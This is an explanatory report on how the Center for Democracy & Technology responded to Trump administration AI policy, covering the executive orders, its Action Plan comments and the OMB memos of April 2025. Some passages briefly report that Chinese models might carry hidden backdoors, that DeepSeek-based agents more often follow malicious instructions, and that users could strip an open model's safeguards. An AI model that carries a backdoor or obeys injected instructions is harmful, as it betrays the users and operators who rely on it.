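# How the Center for Democracy &amp; Technology and Its AI Governance Lab Responded to Trump Administration AI Policy from 2025

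## The January 2025 change of AI orders and CDT's first response

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology policy. In 2025 it responded to a series of actions that President Donald Trump's administration took to rewrite federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The administration replaced President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January, requested public comments on a new AI Action Plan, issued two memos in April on how agencies use and buy AI, and released the Action Plan in July. An executive order is a presidential instruction that binds federal agencies. A later president can revoke it, and Trump revoked Biden's within hours of taking office on January 20.

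### CDT and its AI Governance Lab

CDT was founded in 1994 and has a second office in Brussels. It advocates before policymakers and courts in the United States and Europe and works with technology companies on their policies and product designs, according to *Alexandra Reeve Givens*, Just Security's profile of CDT's chief executive. Givens, a former chief counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee, gave CDT's first public comments on the change of orders. She was still chief executive in November 2026, when she told Hendrix in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (2026) that lawmakers were sitting idly by while Americans wanted action on AI.

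The AI Governance Lab, a unit of CDT, started in 2023 with money from the Ford Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Siegel Family Endowment, according to Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*. Its founding director, Miranda Bogen, had co-authored research at the policy group Upturn on how Facebook's ad delivery could produce biased outcomes, then led responsible AI strategy at Facebook's parent company, Meta. At the launch, she told IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, that she wanted the debate on AI regulation to move from high-level concepts to practical detail.

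Most of the Lab's work since then concerns AI companies and ways to check what they build. In January 2025 it published Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey of ways to audit AI systems. Later that year it published a playbook for companies on putting responsible AI principles into practice, which CDT announced in its newsletter *Ensuring AI Works for People* (2025). Bogen still led the Lab in late November 2026. By then she was arguing that outside testing of AI models cannot change what companies do unless other tools back it up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

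The Equity in Civic Technology team, rather than the AI Governance Lab, handles most of CDT's work on government use of AI, which is a large part of the 2025 events. In an August 2025 newsletter, CDT (2025) credited that team with guidance for public agencies considering AI projects and with roadmaps to the state laws and executive actions that govern them. CDT's staff page also lists teams for privacy and data, security and surveillance, and free expression. Staff from these teams speak for CDT on their own subjects, as Jake Laperruque did in testimony on police use of facial recognition. In January 2025 Givens spoke for CDT as a whole, and neither of the news outlets that quoted her connected her remarks with the Lab.

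### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with eight principles, which cover areas including safety and security, support for workers, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Most of the provisions that follow required agencies to write documents by set deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods, had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development. These included a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing AI risks, and procedures for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). The Treasury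 had 150 days to publish a report on AI-related cybersecurity for financial institutions.

The order also led to two memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on how to use and buy AI. M-24-10, issued in March 2024, directed agencies to appoint chief AI officers and apply minimum safeguards to AI that could affect people's rights or safety. M-24-18, issued in October 2024, covered purchasing. *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy* (2025), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, adds that the purchasing memo was meant to keep agencies from depending on a single vendor.

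Section 4.2 of the order reached private companies. Biden relied there on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national defense. The Commerce Department was to require reports "on an ongoing basis" from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance, actual or easily achieved, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Helping non-experts make biological weapons was one example. Companies had to report three kinds of information:

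- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Section 4.2 required companies to report information about these models but did not give the government power to block their release.

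### What the revocation ended and what it left

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many of Biden's other actions. IAPP reported that pending rulemaking under the order stopped that day, as did the requirement that companies submit safety-test results to the government. The revocation also ended the order's requirements that agencies overseeing critical infrastructure assess AI risks in their sectors every year and that the Commerce Department keep its reporting thresholds up to date. Agencies could still choose to do the assessments.

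Most of the documents produced under Biden's AI order survived its revocation. The Biden administration had reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the order apart from a few 2025 deadlines, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that the finished reports and recommendations would probably stay unless agencies replaced them. The two OMB memos also remained for the moment. So did the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which had signed testing agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and two orders on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity that Biden had issued in his last weeks. Trump revoked the infrastructure order on July 23, 2025, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

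Work did not necessarily continue on the policies that formally survived the repeal. Eric Gastfriend, director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the Monday repeal. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, reported his comment that Friday, after Trump had signed a replacement order.

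### Executive Order 14179, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on January 23. It takes up about a page and a half in the Federal Register. Section 1, on the order's purpose, says that American AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and that the order clears away existing policies "that act as barriers to American AI innovation". The order does not specify those policies, and the only Biden-era documents it identifies are Executive Order 14110 and the two OMB memos.

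Section 2, a single sentence, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The instructions that follow all use this policy as their standard. Section 3 keeps the statutory definition of AI that Biden had used.

Section 4 gave three officials 180 days, until July 22, 2025, to send the president an action plan for achieving that policy. They were the national security adviser, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (a new post that went to the venture capitalist David Sacks) and the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The science assistant usually also heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which later led work on the plan.

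Under section 5(a), the same three officials were to "immediately" review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that were, or might be, inconsistent with section 2 or an obstacle to it. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where that took time, they were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The standard is loose enough that officials could target almost any safeguard that costs developers money, or spare one they think helps American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025) calls this a 180-day review, but the order applies that deadline only to the action plan and sets no end date for the review.

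Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days, until March 24, to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" to fit the new policy. CFR's analyst expected these revisions to be where the change had its practical effect, because the memos and the agencies' compliance plans governed how the executive branch adopted AI. The instruction to revise the memos also left OMB room to keep much of their content. OMB issued new versions in April. The order did not mention the AI Safety Institute.

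### Givens's two statements and the case for repeal

Givens made both statements in the few days between the two orders, when Biden's order had been repealed but not yet replaced. In Associated Press' *Trump Rescinds Biden's Executive Order on AI Safety*, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) carried on January 22, she said the reports were written and available for anyone to build on. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she added. She also said the reports were already informing companies, federal agencies and state governments.

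Givens's remark was right about the reports and guidance, and others said much the same. CFR's analyst wrote two days later that the order's tasks were essentially complete and that its repeal therefore "had little substantive impact". But the remark goes too far if applied to the whole order. A duty to report "on an ongoing basis" cannot be complete while companies are still training new models, and a yearly risk assessment is due again the next year. The Associated Press story that quoted Givens also described the company reporting as a key provision still in effect until that Monday. Her remark followed a passage about the agencies' studies, so she may have meant only those. Finished guidance was also less secure than her wording implied, because agencies can withdraw it, and the next day Trump told them to look for things to withdraw.

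In her other statement, to the trade publication MeriTalk, Givens said agencies had put a great deal of time into guidance that supported AI adoption while respecting people's rights and safety. She said this work was "largely in line with the priorities President Trump laid out" in his first term, and that continuing to adopt AI responsibly was in everyone's interest, with or without the order. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution similarly told IAPP that the broad strokes of Biden's order resembled Trump's earlier ones, which included plans for trustworthy AI that protects privacy and individual rights. The White House also presented its new order as building on Trump's first-term actions. The comparison is strongest for agencies' own use of AI and for technical standards. It is weaker for compulsory reports from AI developers, and Givens did not explicitly apply it to them.

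Alondra Nelson, who had been acting director of OSTP under Biden, was much harsher. She described the revocation to the Associated Press as a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement" and said it showed less concern for privacy, civil rights and the safety of advanced systems. She later called the replacement "backward looking" because agencies would spend their time reviewing programs "that are already helping people" with a view to ending them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, another Washington advocacy group, called the new order "irresponsible" in a January 31 statement and disputed that basic transparency and reporting had slowed AI at all (EPIC 2025). Givens criticized the repeal more gently than either, and gave the new administration a reason to keep the work by treating it as partly Trump's own. Her argument included no defense of the reporting duty,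 the part of the order that the repeal had most clearly ended.

The administration argued that Biden's order held companies back. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and to government control over AI development, which it said threatened American technological leadership. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument the previous summer, warning of onerous regulation while China moved ahead. Trump's campaign platform had also complained that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

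The evidence offered for the burden was thin. The fact sheet has no example of a product or company that the order delayed. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale and friendly to the new administration, declined to tell the Associated Press what in the order was harmful. "Control" is also a strong word for a duty to disclose. MeriTalk reported that federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI at the end of 2024, up from 757 a year earlier, so the order had not stopped the government from adopting the technology. That is little evidence of how the order affected private developers, and the reports they filed were confidential. Because the public knew almost nothing about how the exchanges worked, it is about as hard to show that they made anyone safer as that they slowed anyone down.

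In a December 2025 order, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". He again credited the removal of Biden's constraints in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Yet that order also brought back a form of government access to new models. It asks developers of the most capable models to let the government examine them, with a focus on cyber risks, for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. Unlike under Biden's order, companies can decline to take part, which the same analysis warns could leave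 gaps in what the government sees.

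## CDT's March 2025 recommendations for the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 called for an AI Action Plan but left its content open. On February 6, 2025, the government used the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) to ask the public what the plan should include. A request for information (RFI) is a call for comments before the government settles a policy. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, ran the RFI on behalf of OSTP. Anyone could submit up to 15 pages by March 15.

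The notice listed about twenty possible subjects, including chips, data centers, privacy, procurement and export controls. It did not list civil rights or discrimination, though respondents could raise any relevant topic. It also stated as fact that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI".

NITRD's *Comments Received* page holds 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and off-topic submissions. Most have little to do with the issues CDT raised. IAPP found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded were worried about copyright, and that about 755 responses came from organizations and academics. Many of the organizations supported NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

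Industry groups mostly wanted faster AI adoption and fewer rules. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable asked for federal law to override state AI laws, according to Just Security's comparison of the main submissions, and OpenAI called the government's own use of AI "unacceptably low". The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025) also listed faster adoption as the first of its seven priorities. CDT took no position on state laws or copyright, and it urged more caution than most on government adoption.

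### The argument from Trump's first term

In its March 14 comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) argued that three documents from Trump's first term had already set out the principles the plan needed.

The earliest, the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), set a national AI strategy. CDT quoted the order's aims of reducing barriers to safe AI testing and deployment, and protecting civil liberties and privacy so that the public would trust AI.

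The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) covered agencies' own use of AI. Under its nine principles, that use must be:

- lawful and respectful of the nation's values;
- purposeful and performance-driven;
- accurate, reliable and effective;
- safe, secure and resilient;
- understandable;
- responsible and traceable;
- regularly monitored;
- transparent;
- accountable.

The order also required each agency to list its non-classified uses of AI every year and, as far as practicable, publish the list.

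In the third document, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (OMB memo M-21-06), Vought (2020) told agencies how to approach rules for AI in the private sector. CDT stressed its advice that agencies weigh risks to privacy, civil rights and safety, and consider fairness and transparency.

CDT argued that both parties, NIST and companies had since adopted these principles. The evidence is strongest for Congress. A 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, made the inventories a legal requirement. It also required OMB to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960 when writing guidance, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text. NIST's framework describes trustworthy AI in similar terms, and a bipartisan House task force endorsed similar principles in 2024. For companies, CDT pointed to published principles from Google, Microsoft, McKinsey and Accenture. Those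 principles are general enough that the companies could have reached them without Trump's orders, and publishing them is weak evidence that a company follows them.

In the last step of its argument, CDT claimed that safeguards produce trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption brings investment and innovation. CDT offered no data to support this, but Trump's 2020 order includes the central claim that adoption of AI "will depend significantly on public trust".

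Givens had already cited Trump's first term as precedent in January, and the submission added specific documents from that term. This appeal may have carried particular weight at OMB because Russell Vought, who signed M-21-06, was again its director in March 2025, when the office was rewriting Biden's two memos. Other groups made the same appeal, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) also began its comments with Executive Order 13859.

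CDT left Biden's order and his two OMB memos out of this history and the rest of the submission, even though some of what it wanted to keep came from them. It asked the administration to preserve chief AI officers as part of "existing" governance structures but did not say that Biden's M-24-10 had required agencies to appoint them. It defended NIST's work but did not explicitly ask to keep the AI Safety Institute, which Anthropic and the Center for Data Innovation wanted to preserve.

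CDT also gave little weight to the deregulatory side of M-21-06. According to *The Government's Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (2020), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memo made innovation and growth the top priority and told agencies to avoid rules that hampered them, so an official could also cite it to argue for fewer rules. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* criticized the memo at the time.

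New America (2025), a Washington think tank, drew on much of the same history but disputed what it called the "foundational assumption" of Executive Order 14179, that Biden's policies had hampered American competitiveness. It argued that Biden had built on Trump's earlier work and that much of Biden's order served the "human flourishing" Trump said he wanted. It also asked OMB to keep the safety and transparency requirements of M-24-10.

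CDT's approach was easier for the administration to accept, but it didn't address the claim that Biden's order had held companies back. A reader could agree with CDT's whole account of the first term and still believe that claim. New America did challenge it, but by citing continuity between the presidents rather than figures on what the order had cost developers.

Both groups assumed that the second Trump administration still valued what the first had written, although there were already signs that it did not. New America cited news reports that NIST had stopped seeking scientific partners with expertise in "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" and now emphasized "removing ideological bias".

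### NIST standards and the Lab's argument about measurement

CDT's first requests were that the plan direct NIST, which has no power to regulate, to keep developing standards and test methods, and that civil society groups have a real part in that work. CDT wanted the standards to address harms that AI already causes, including privacy violations, discrimination and systems that do not work or do not suit their purpose. It wanted these harms addressed alongside the risk that advanced models could help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

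On civil society's role and the focus on present harms, CDT cited a March 2024 paper by Miranda Bogen, the AI Governance Lab's director, about the consortium attached to NIST's AI Safety Institute. On measurement, it cited *Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements*, which Bogen wrote with Amy Winecoff. Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Center for Democracy & Technology* identifies Winecoff as a fellow in the Lab. Lab staff may have contributed to other parts of the submission, but only these passages credit their papers.

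Researchers cannot directly observe a quality such as fairness or safety, which they call a construct, so they have to choose something countable to represent it. CDT argued that different choices of measure support different conclusions about the same system.

In a hypothetical example, an agency uses an AI tool to approve or deny benefits for two groups of 100 applicants each. In Group A, 60 applicants are eligible, and the tool approves 54 of them plus 4 ineligible applicants. In Group B, 30 are eligible, and the tool approves 27 of them plus 7 ineligible applicants.

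| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants approved | 58% | 34% |
| Share of eligible applicants wrongly denied | 10% | 10% |
| Share of denied applicants who were eligible | 14% | 5% |

Judging by approval rates, the tool seems to favor Group A. But eligible people face the same risk of wrongful denial in both groups, and among people the tool denies, those in Group A are about three times as likely to have been denied wrongly. All three figures are correct, so an agency that reports only one has already chosen a definition of fairness.

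CDT therefore asked NIST for guidance on whether measurements are valid and reliable. A valid measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and a reliable one gives consistent results when repeated. In the example, the figures would be much less valid if the agency's records of who was eligible were wrong. CDT thought small businesses would benefit most from this guidance because they often lack the expertise to judge AI products.

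Researchers outside CDT have described the same problem. The position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) argues that it is hard to know what current AI evaluations measure, and recommends methods that social scientists developed to measure contested concepts such as democracy. An article in Lawfare noted that the playbook accompanying NIST's framework links to dozens of testing methods but gives no standard for choosing among them or judging whether a result is acceptable.

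CDT's request would only partly close that gap, because it did not ask NIST to set passing scores. Better measurement may also be too narrow a goal. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that models learn to perform for the test and that oversight should rely less on benchmarks.

### Six practices for government AI

CDT accepted that AI could improve federal services and reduce fraud, but warned that the government could waste money on "snake oil" and that people could wrongly lose benefits or become police targets. It cited an algorithm that cut home care in Arkansas, a failed school chatbot in Los Angeles and a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. All three cases come from state or local government, so they show that such harms happen, but not how common they are in federal agencies.

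CDT asked that the plan center on six practices:

- Risk assessment and mitigation: agencies identify the risks of each use and apply stronger safeguards where it could significantly affect someone's privacy, safety, liberty or legal rights.
- Testing and evaluation: agencies test systems before and after deployment, under real conditions, including for bias against legally protected groups.
- Centralized governance and oversight: agencies keep their chief AI officers and AI governance boards, and the council that brings those officers together.
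- Privacy and security: agencies apply existing rules, such as privacy impact assessments, and guard against new ways for data to leak.
- Public engagement: agencies seek views through hearings, comment periods and direct consultation with affected communities.
- Transparency and disclosure: agencies build on their inventories, tell people when high-risk AI affects them and let them appeal.

To increase transparency, CDT also recommended that prosecutors tell defendants when AI produced evidence or leads against them. It asked the administration to disclose how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was using AI. The dispute over DOGE's AI use grew after OMB issued its new memos in April.

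Some of these requests went further than Trump's 2020 order, which does not mention bias testing or a right to appeal. The order refers to civil rights mainly as law that agencies must obey, and it states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. CDT had better support for notice and appeal from the House task force, which had recommended both.

### Oversight of classified uses

Trump's first-term framework gave CDT's recommendations the least support on national security. Executive Order 13960 exempts the Defense Department, agencies wholly within the intelligence community, and AI in national security systems. But CDT argued that national security uses of AI need especially strong oversight, because life or liberty may depend on them and secrecy can hide abuse.

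CDT proposed that officials review AI inventories, impact assessments and legal memos for declassification, and report regularly to the relevant committees of Congress. Senior officials would approve the riskiest uses after consulting legal, civil rights and privacy staff. CDT also wanted an independent body within the executive branch, with technical expertise and the power to see classified information. In May 2024 testimony, Jake Laperruque of CDT had recommended that Congress create such a body.

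The independent body would address a weakness, since without it an agency that keeps its AI secret is largely checking itself. But CDT did not explain in the submission who would appoint the members or what would stop a president from removing them. A body inside the executive branch would need protection against such removals to be independent of the agencies it oversees.

### Enforcing existing law against companies

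For the private sector, CDT recommended that agencies use powers they already had. It wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, against companies that sell AI unfit for its purpose or mislead customers about what it can do. It wanted agencies that oversee particular industries to publish guidance, adapt their rules and act against companies whose use of AI broke those rules. CDT suggested the Chief AI Officers Council as one place for agencies to coordinate.

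These requests needed no new law, which suited the plan because the president could not use it to legislate. They depended on agencies choosing to bring cases, and they left a gap where no existing law applied. CDT did not ask for anything like the reporting duty that had ended with Biden's order, though it did suggest that the government consider what information it might need from developers of open models.

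### The case for open-weight models

CDT's most detailed argument was for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It argued that these models let startups and academics build on advanced AI, help businesses adopt it, and keep a few companies from controlling a technology that shapes what people read and know. CDT opposed restrictions on developing them, including export controls. A developer that posts a model online cannot easily keep it inside the United States, so an export ban would in effect prevent its release.

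To support this work, CDT asked the administration to prioritize the National AI Research Resource. The resource, then a pilot, gives researchers computing power, data and tools they could not otherwise afford.

CDT warned that if the United States stifled its own open models, foreign ones would probably replace them as the basis for much of the AI economy. It cited DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025. CDT added that Chinese models could repeat government talking points and might contain hidden "backdoors" that weaken any product built on them.

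CDT's position on restricting open models was that "the evidence does not warrant such restrictions at this time". A 2024 Commerce Department study had also found the evidence insufficient, without ruling out restrictions later. Supporters of restrictions argue that developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it and that users can remove its safeguards. CDT accepted that open models carried risks and asked the government to monitor whether limits might become necessary.

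The evidence of risk has since grown. In September 2026, an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House select committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Mythos Preview's American developer had withheld it from general release five months earlier. Users could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. A US restriction on American developers would not have stopped Zhipu, though it could keep American companies from releasing equally dangerous models.

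The voluntary standards that CDT preferred have also made limited progress. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation approaches the paper recommended, and most met none.

### Did a US restriction drive companies to Chinese models?

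The same House report bears directly on CDT's warning. The two committees' Republican chairs, who wrote it, investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), published in The Record, reported that the chairs found startups and large companies adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and worked well. The chairs also concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance.

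None of those reasons is a US limit on open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated that September, reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The committees had opened their investigation in April, so companies had turned to Chinese models while American developers were free to publish their own. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's research lab reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 both outperformed the Anthropic models it had used before, at lower cost.

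US controls on chip exports may have contributed to China's lead in open-weight AI. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* links Chinese developers' focus on efficient models to these controls. One reason companies want efficient models is that they are cheaper to run. The controls limited what China could buy, whereas CDT had warned about limits on what Americans could release.

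CDT's prediction remains untested because it was about what would happen if the United States restricted its open models, which it did not do. Restrictions might have sped up the shift to Chinese models. The evidence does show that leaving American developers free to publish was not enough to keep their models in the lead. The research resource CDT wanted would have helped academics and startups, but it would not by itself have given a company like DoorDash a cheaper American model.

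The shift is also incomplete. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large businesses, though many were experimenting with them. The House chairs believed Chinese models were already widely used but acknowledged that much of this use was hard to track.

CDT's concern about security has more support. The think tank CNAS (2026) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. This is evidence of weak defenses, not of a deliberate backdoor.

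Congress has so far moved toward supporting American open models, as CDT preferred. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to promote them and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House chairs also recommended an American open-weight initiative and proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. CDT had not addressed whether to restrict Chinese models when it argued against restrictions on American developers.

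## The April 2025 rules for government AI and CDT's doubts about enforcement

OMB replaced Biden's two AI memos on April 3, 2025, ten days after the deadline in Executive Order 14179. The new memos are M-25-21, which governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, which governs how they buy it. Both are binding on agencies, so they were an early test of whether the safeguards CDT wanted would survive under Trump.

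On March 6, CDT and 16 other organizations asked OMB to have agencies keep publishing their AI inventories in the detail that Biden's M-24-10 required. They made the request in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), a letter to Vought and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. ACLU (2025), a letter that the American Civil Liberties Union and 12 other groups sent the same day, defended M-24-10's safeguards for risky AI and argued that a 2020 law obliged OMB to give agencies guidance on discriminatory effects. CDT did not sign that letter, but it asked for many of the same safeguards in its Action Plan comments eight days later.

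### Which uses count as high-impact

The strictest rules in M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), apply only to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
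- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. The memo also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, police use of facial recognition, benefit decisions, and hiring and firing. An official can override this presumption for a particular use by documenting that it does not meet the definition of high-impact.

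M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. It already used the principal-basis test, but it was stricter about exceptions. Only an agency's chief AI officer could rule out a listed use, and only after a documented risk assessment. The officer then had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can decide and notify the chief AI officer. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision, but OMB receives the decision itself only on request.

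The presumption is also narrower, because M-25-21 applies it only where the AI is a principal basis for the decision, whereas M-24-10 applied it to any AI used for a listed purpose. FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* noted that the new list also leaves out election integrity and the copying of a person's voice or likeness without consent.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

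- test it before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer human review and appeals;
- let users and the public give feedback.

The memo gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed these practices. They must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. M-24-10 had set a deadline of December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year, so the new deadline is 16 months after the original one. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and the seven practices do not apply to intelligence agencies, so the memo includes none of CDT's proposals for oversight of classified AI.

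### A benefits tool under M-25-21

Suppose an agency buys a tool that reads applications for housing aid and recommends approval or denial. A caseworker signs each decision.

The agency first has to classify the tool. Benefit decisions are on the memo's list, and if caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation, the tool's output is clearly a principal basis for those decisions. If the tool only puts documents in order, an official could reasonably conclude that its output is not a principal basis. A risk score that caseworkers weigh alongside an interview is harder to classify, and the memo sets no threshold for it.

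Next, the agency tests the tool. Because the vendor will not share its code, the agency uses 1,000 past claims from people it knows were eligible. The tool wrongly recommends denying 50 of them, or 5%. But 30 of those errors fall on the 200 applicants over 60, an error rate of 15%, compared with 2.5% for the 800 younger applicants. M-24-10 required agencies to look for such significant differences between demographic groups. M-25-21 requires a test but not this comparison, so the agency could report only the overall 5% and proceed.

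The impact assessment then sets out the tool's purpose, expected benefits, costs, data quality, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.

Once the tool is in use, the agency must, "when appropriate", give people who lose benefits access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. It can use its existing appeals process. But none of the seven practices requires it to tell an applicant that AI contributed to the denial, so she might argue that a caseworker misread her income when the software had made the mistake.

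If the agency cannot meet a requirement, its chief AI officer can waive it. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that particular tool, that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify it every year. If the agency neither meets the requirement nor has a waiver, it must shut off the tool's AI function. Biden's memo had nearly the same waiver rules.

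The agency could also postpone most of these duties by calling the project a pilot. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt in and out where possible, and apply the minimum practices where practicable. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but did not exempt them. Since M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, the tool could affect real claims for months before the safeguards became compulsory.

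### How much of CDT's list survived

The table compares M-25-21 with the six practices that CDT had recommended for government AI in March.

| CDT's practice | Result | What M-25-21 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Mostly kept | Impact assessments and extra safeguards for high-impact AI, with exceptions for waivers and pilots |
| Testing and evaluation | Weakened | Testing before and after deployment, but no required comparison between demographic groups |
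| Centralized governance and oversight | Kept | Chief AI officers, governance boards at large agencies and an interagency council |
| Privacy and security | Mostly kept | Compliance with existing privacy rules and consideration of privacy in impact assessments |
| Public engagement | Weakened | A way to submit feedback, "where appropriate" |
| Transparency and disclosure | Partly missing | Public inventories and appeals, but no notice to people whom AI affects |

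The loss of bias testing goes beyond the missing comparison. Under M-24-10, agencies also had to check whether other data could stand in for a protected trait such as race, reduce harmful disparities, and stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 requires agencies to describe any data on protected groups and their plans to mitigate any unlawful discrimination they anticipate, but an agency that has not measured a disparity may not anticipate one. M-25-21 does list discriminatory outputs among the sources of AI risk, so IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* went slightly too far in reporting that algorithmic bias did not appear in the memos at all.

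M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits, and to maintain ways to opt out of AI-enabled decisions. The seven practices include neither duty. CDT had asked for notice and appeal together, and the right to appeal is less useful to someone who does not know that AI was involved.

Biden's memo also required agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights, and not to use it if they concluded from the feedback that it would do more harm than good. M-25-21 recommends methods such as public hearings and usability tests but does not require agencies to seek out the people affected, so an online comment form could be enough.

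### The purchasing memo

M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025 (180 days after the memo), and older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. It excludes common commercial products with minor AI features, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

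Its clearest protection is for agency data. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using nonpublic agency data, or outputs produced from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when the contract reasonably requires it.

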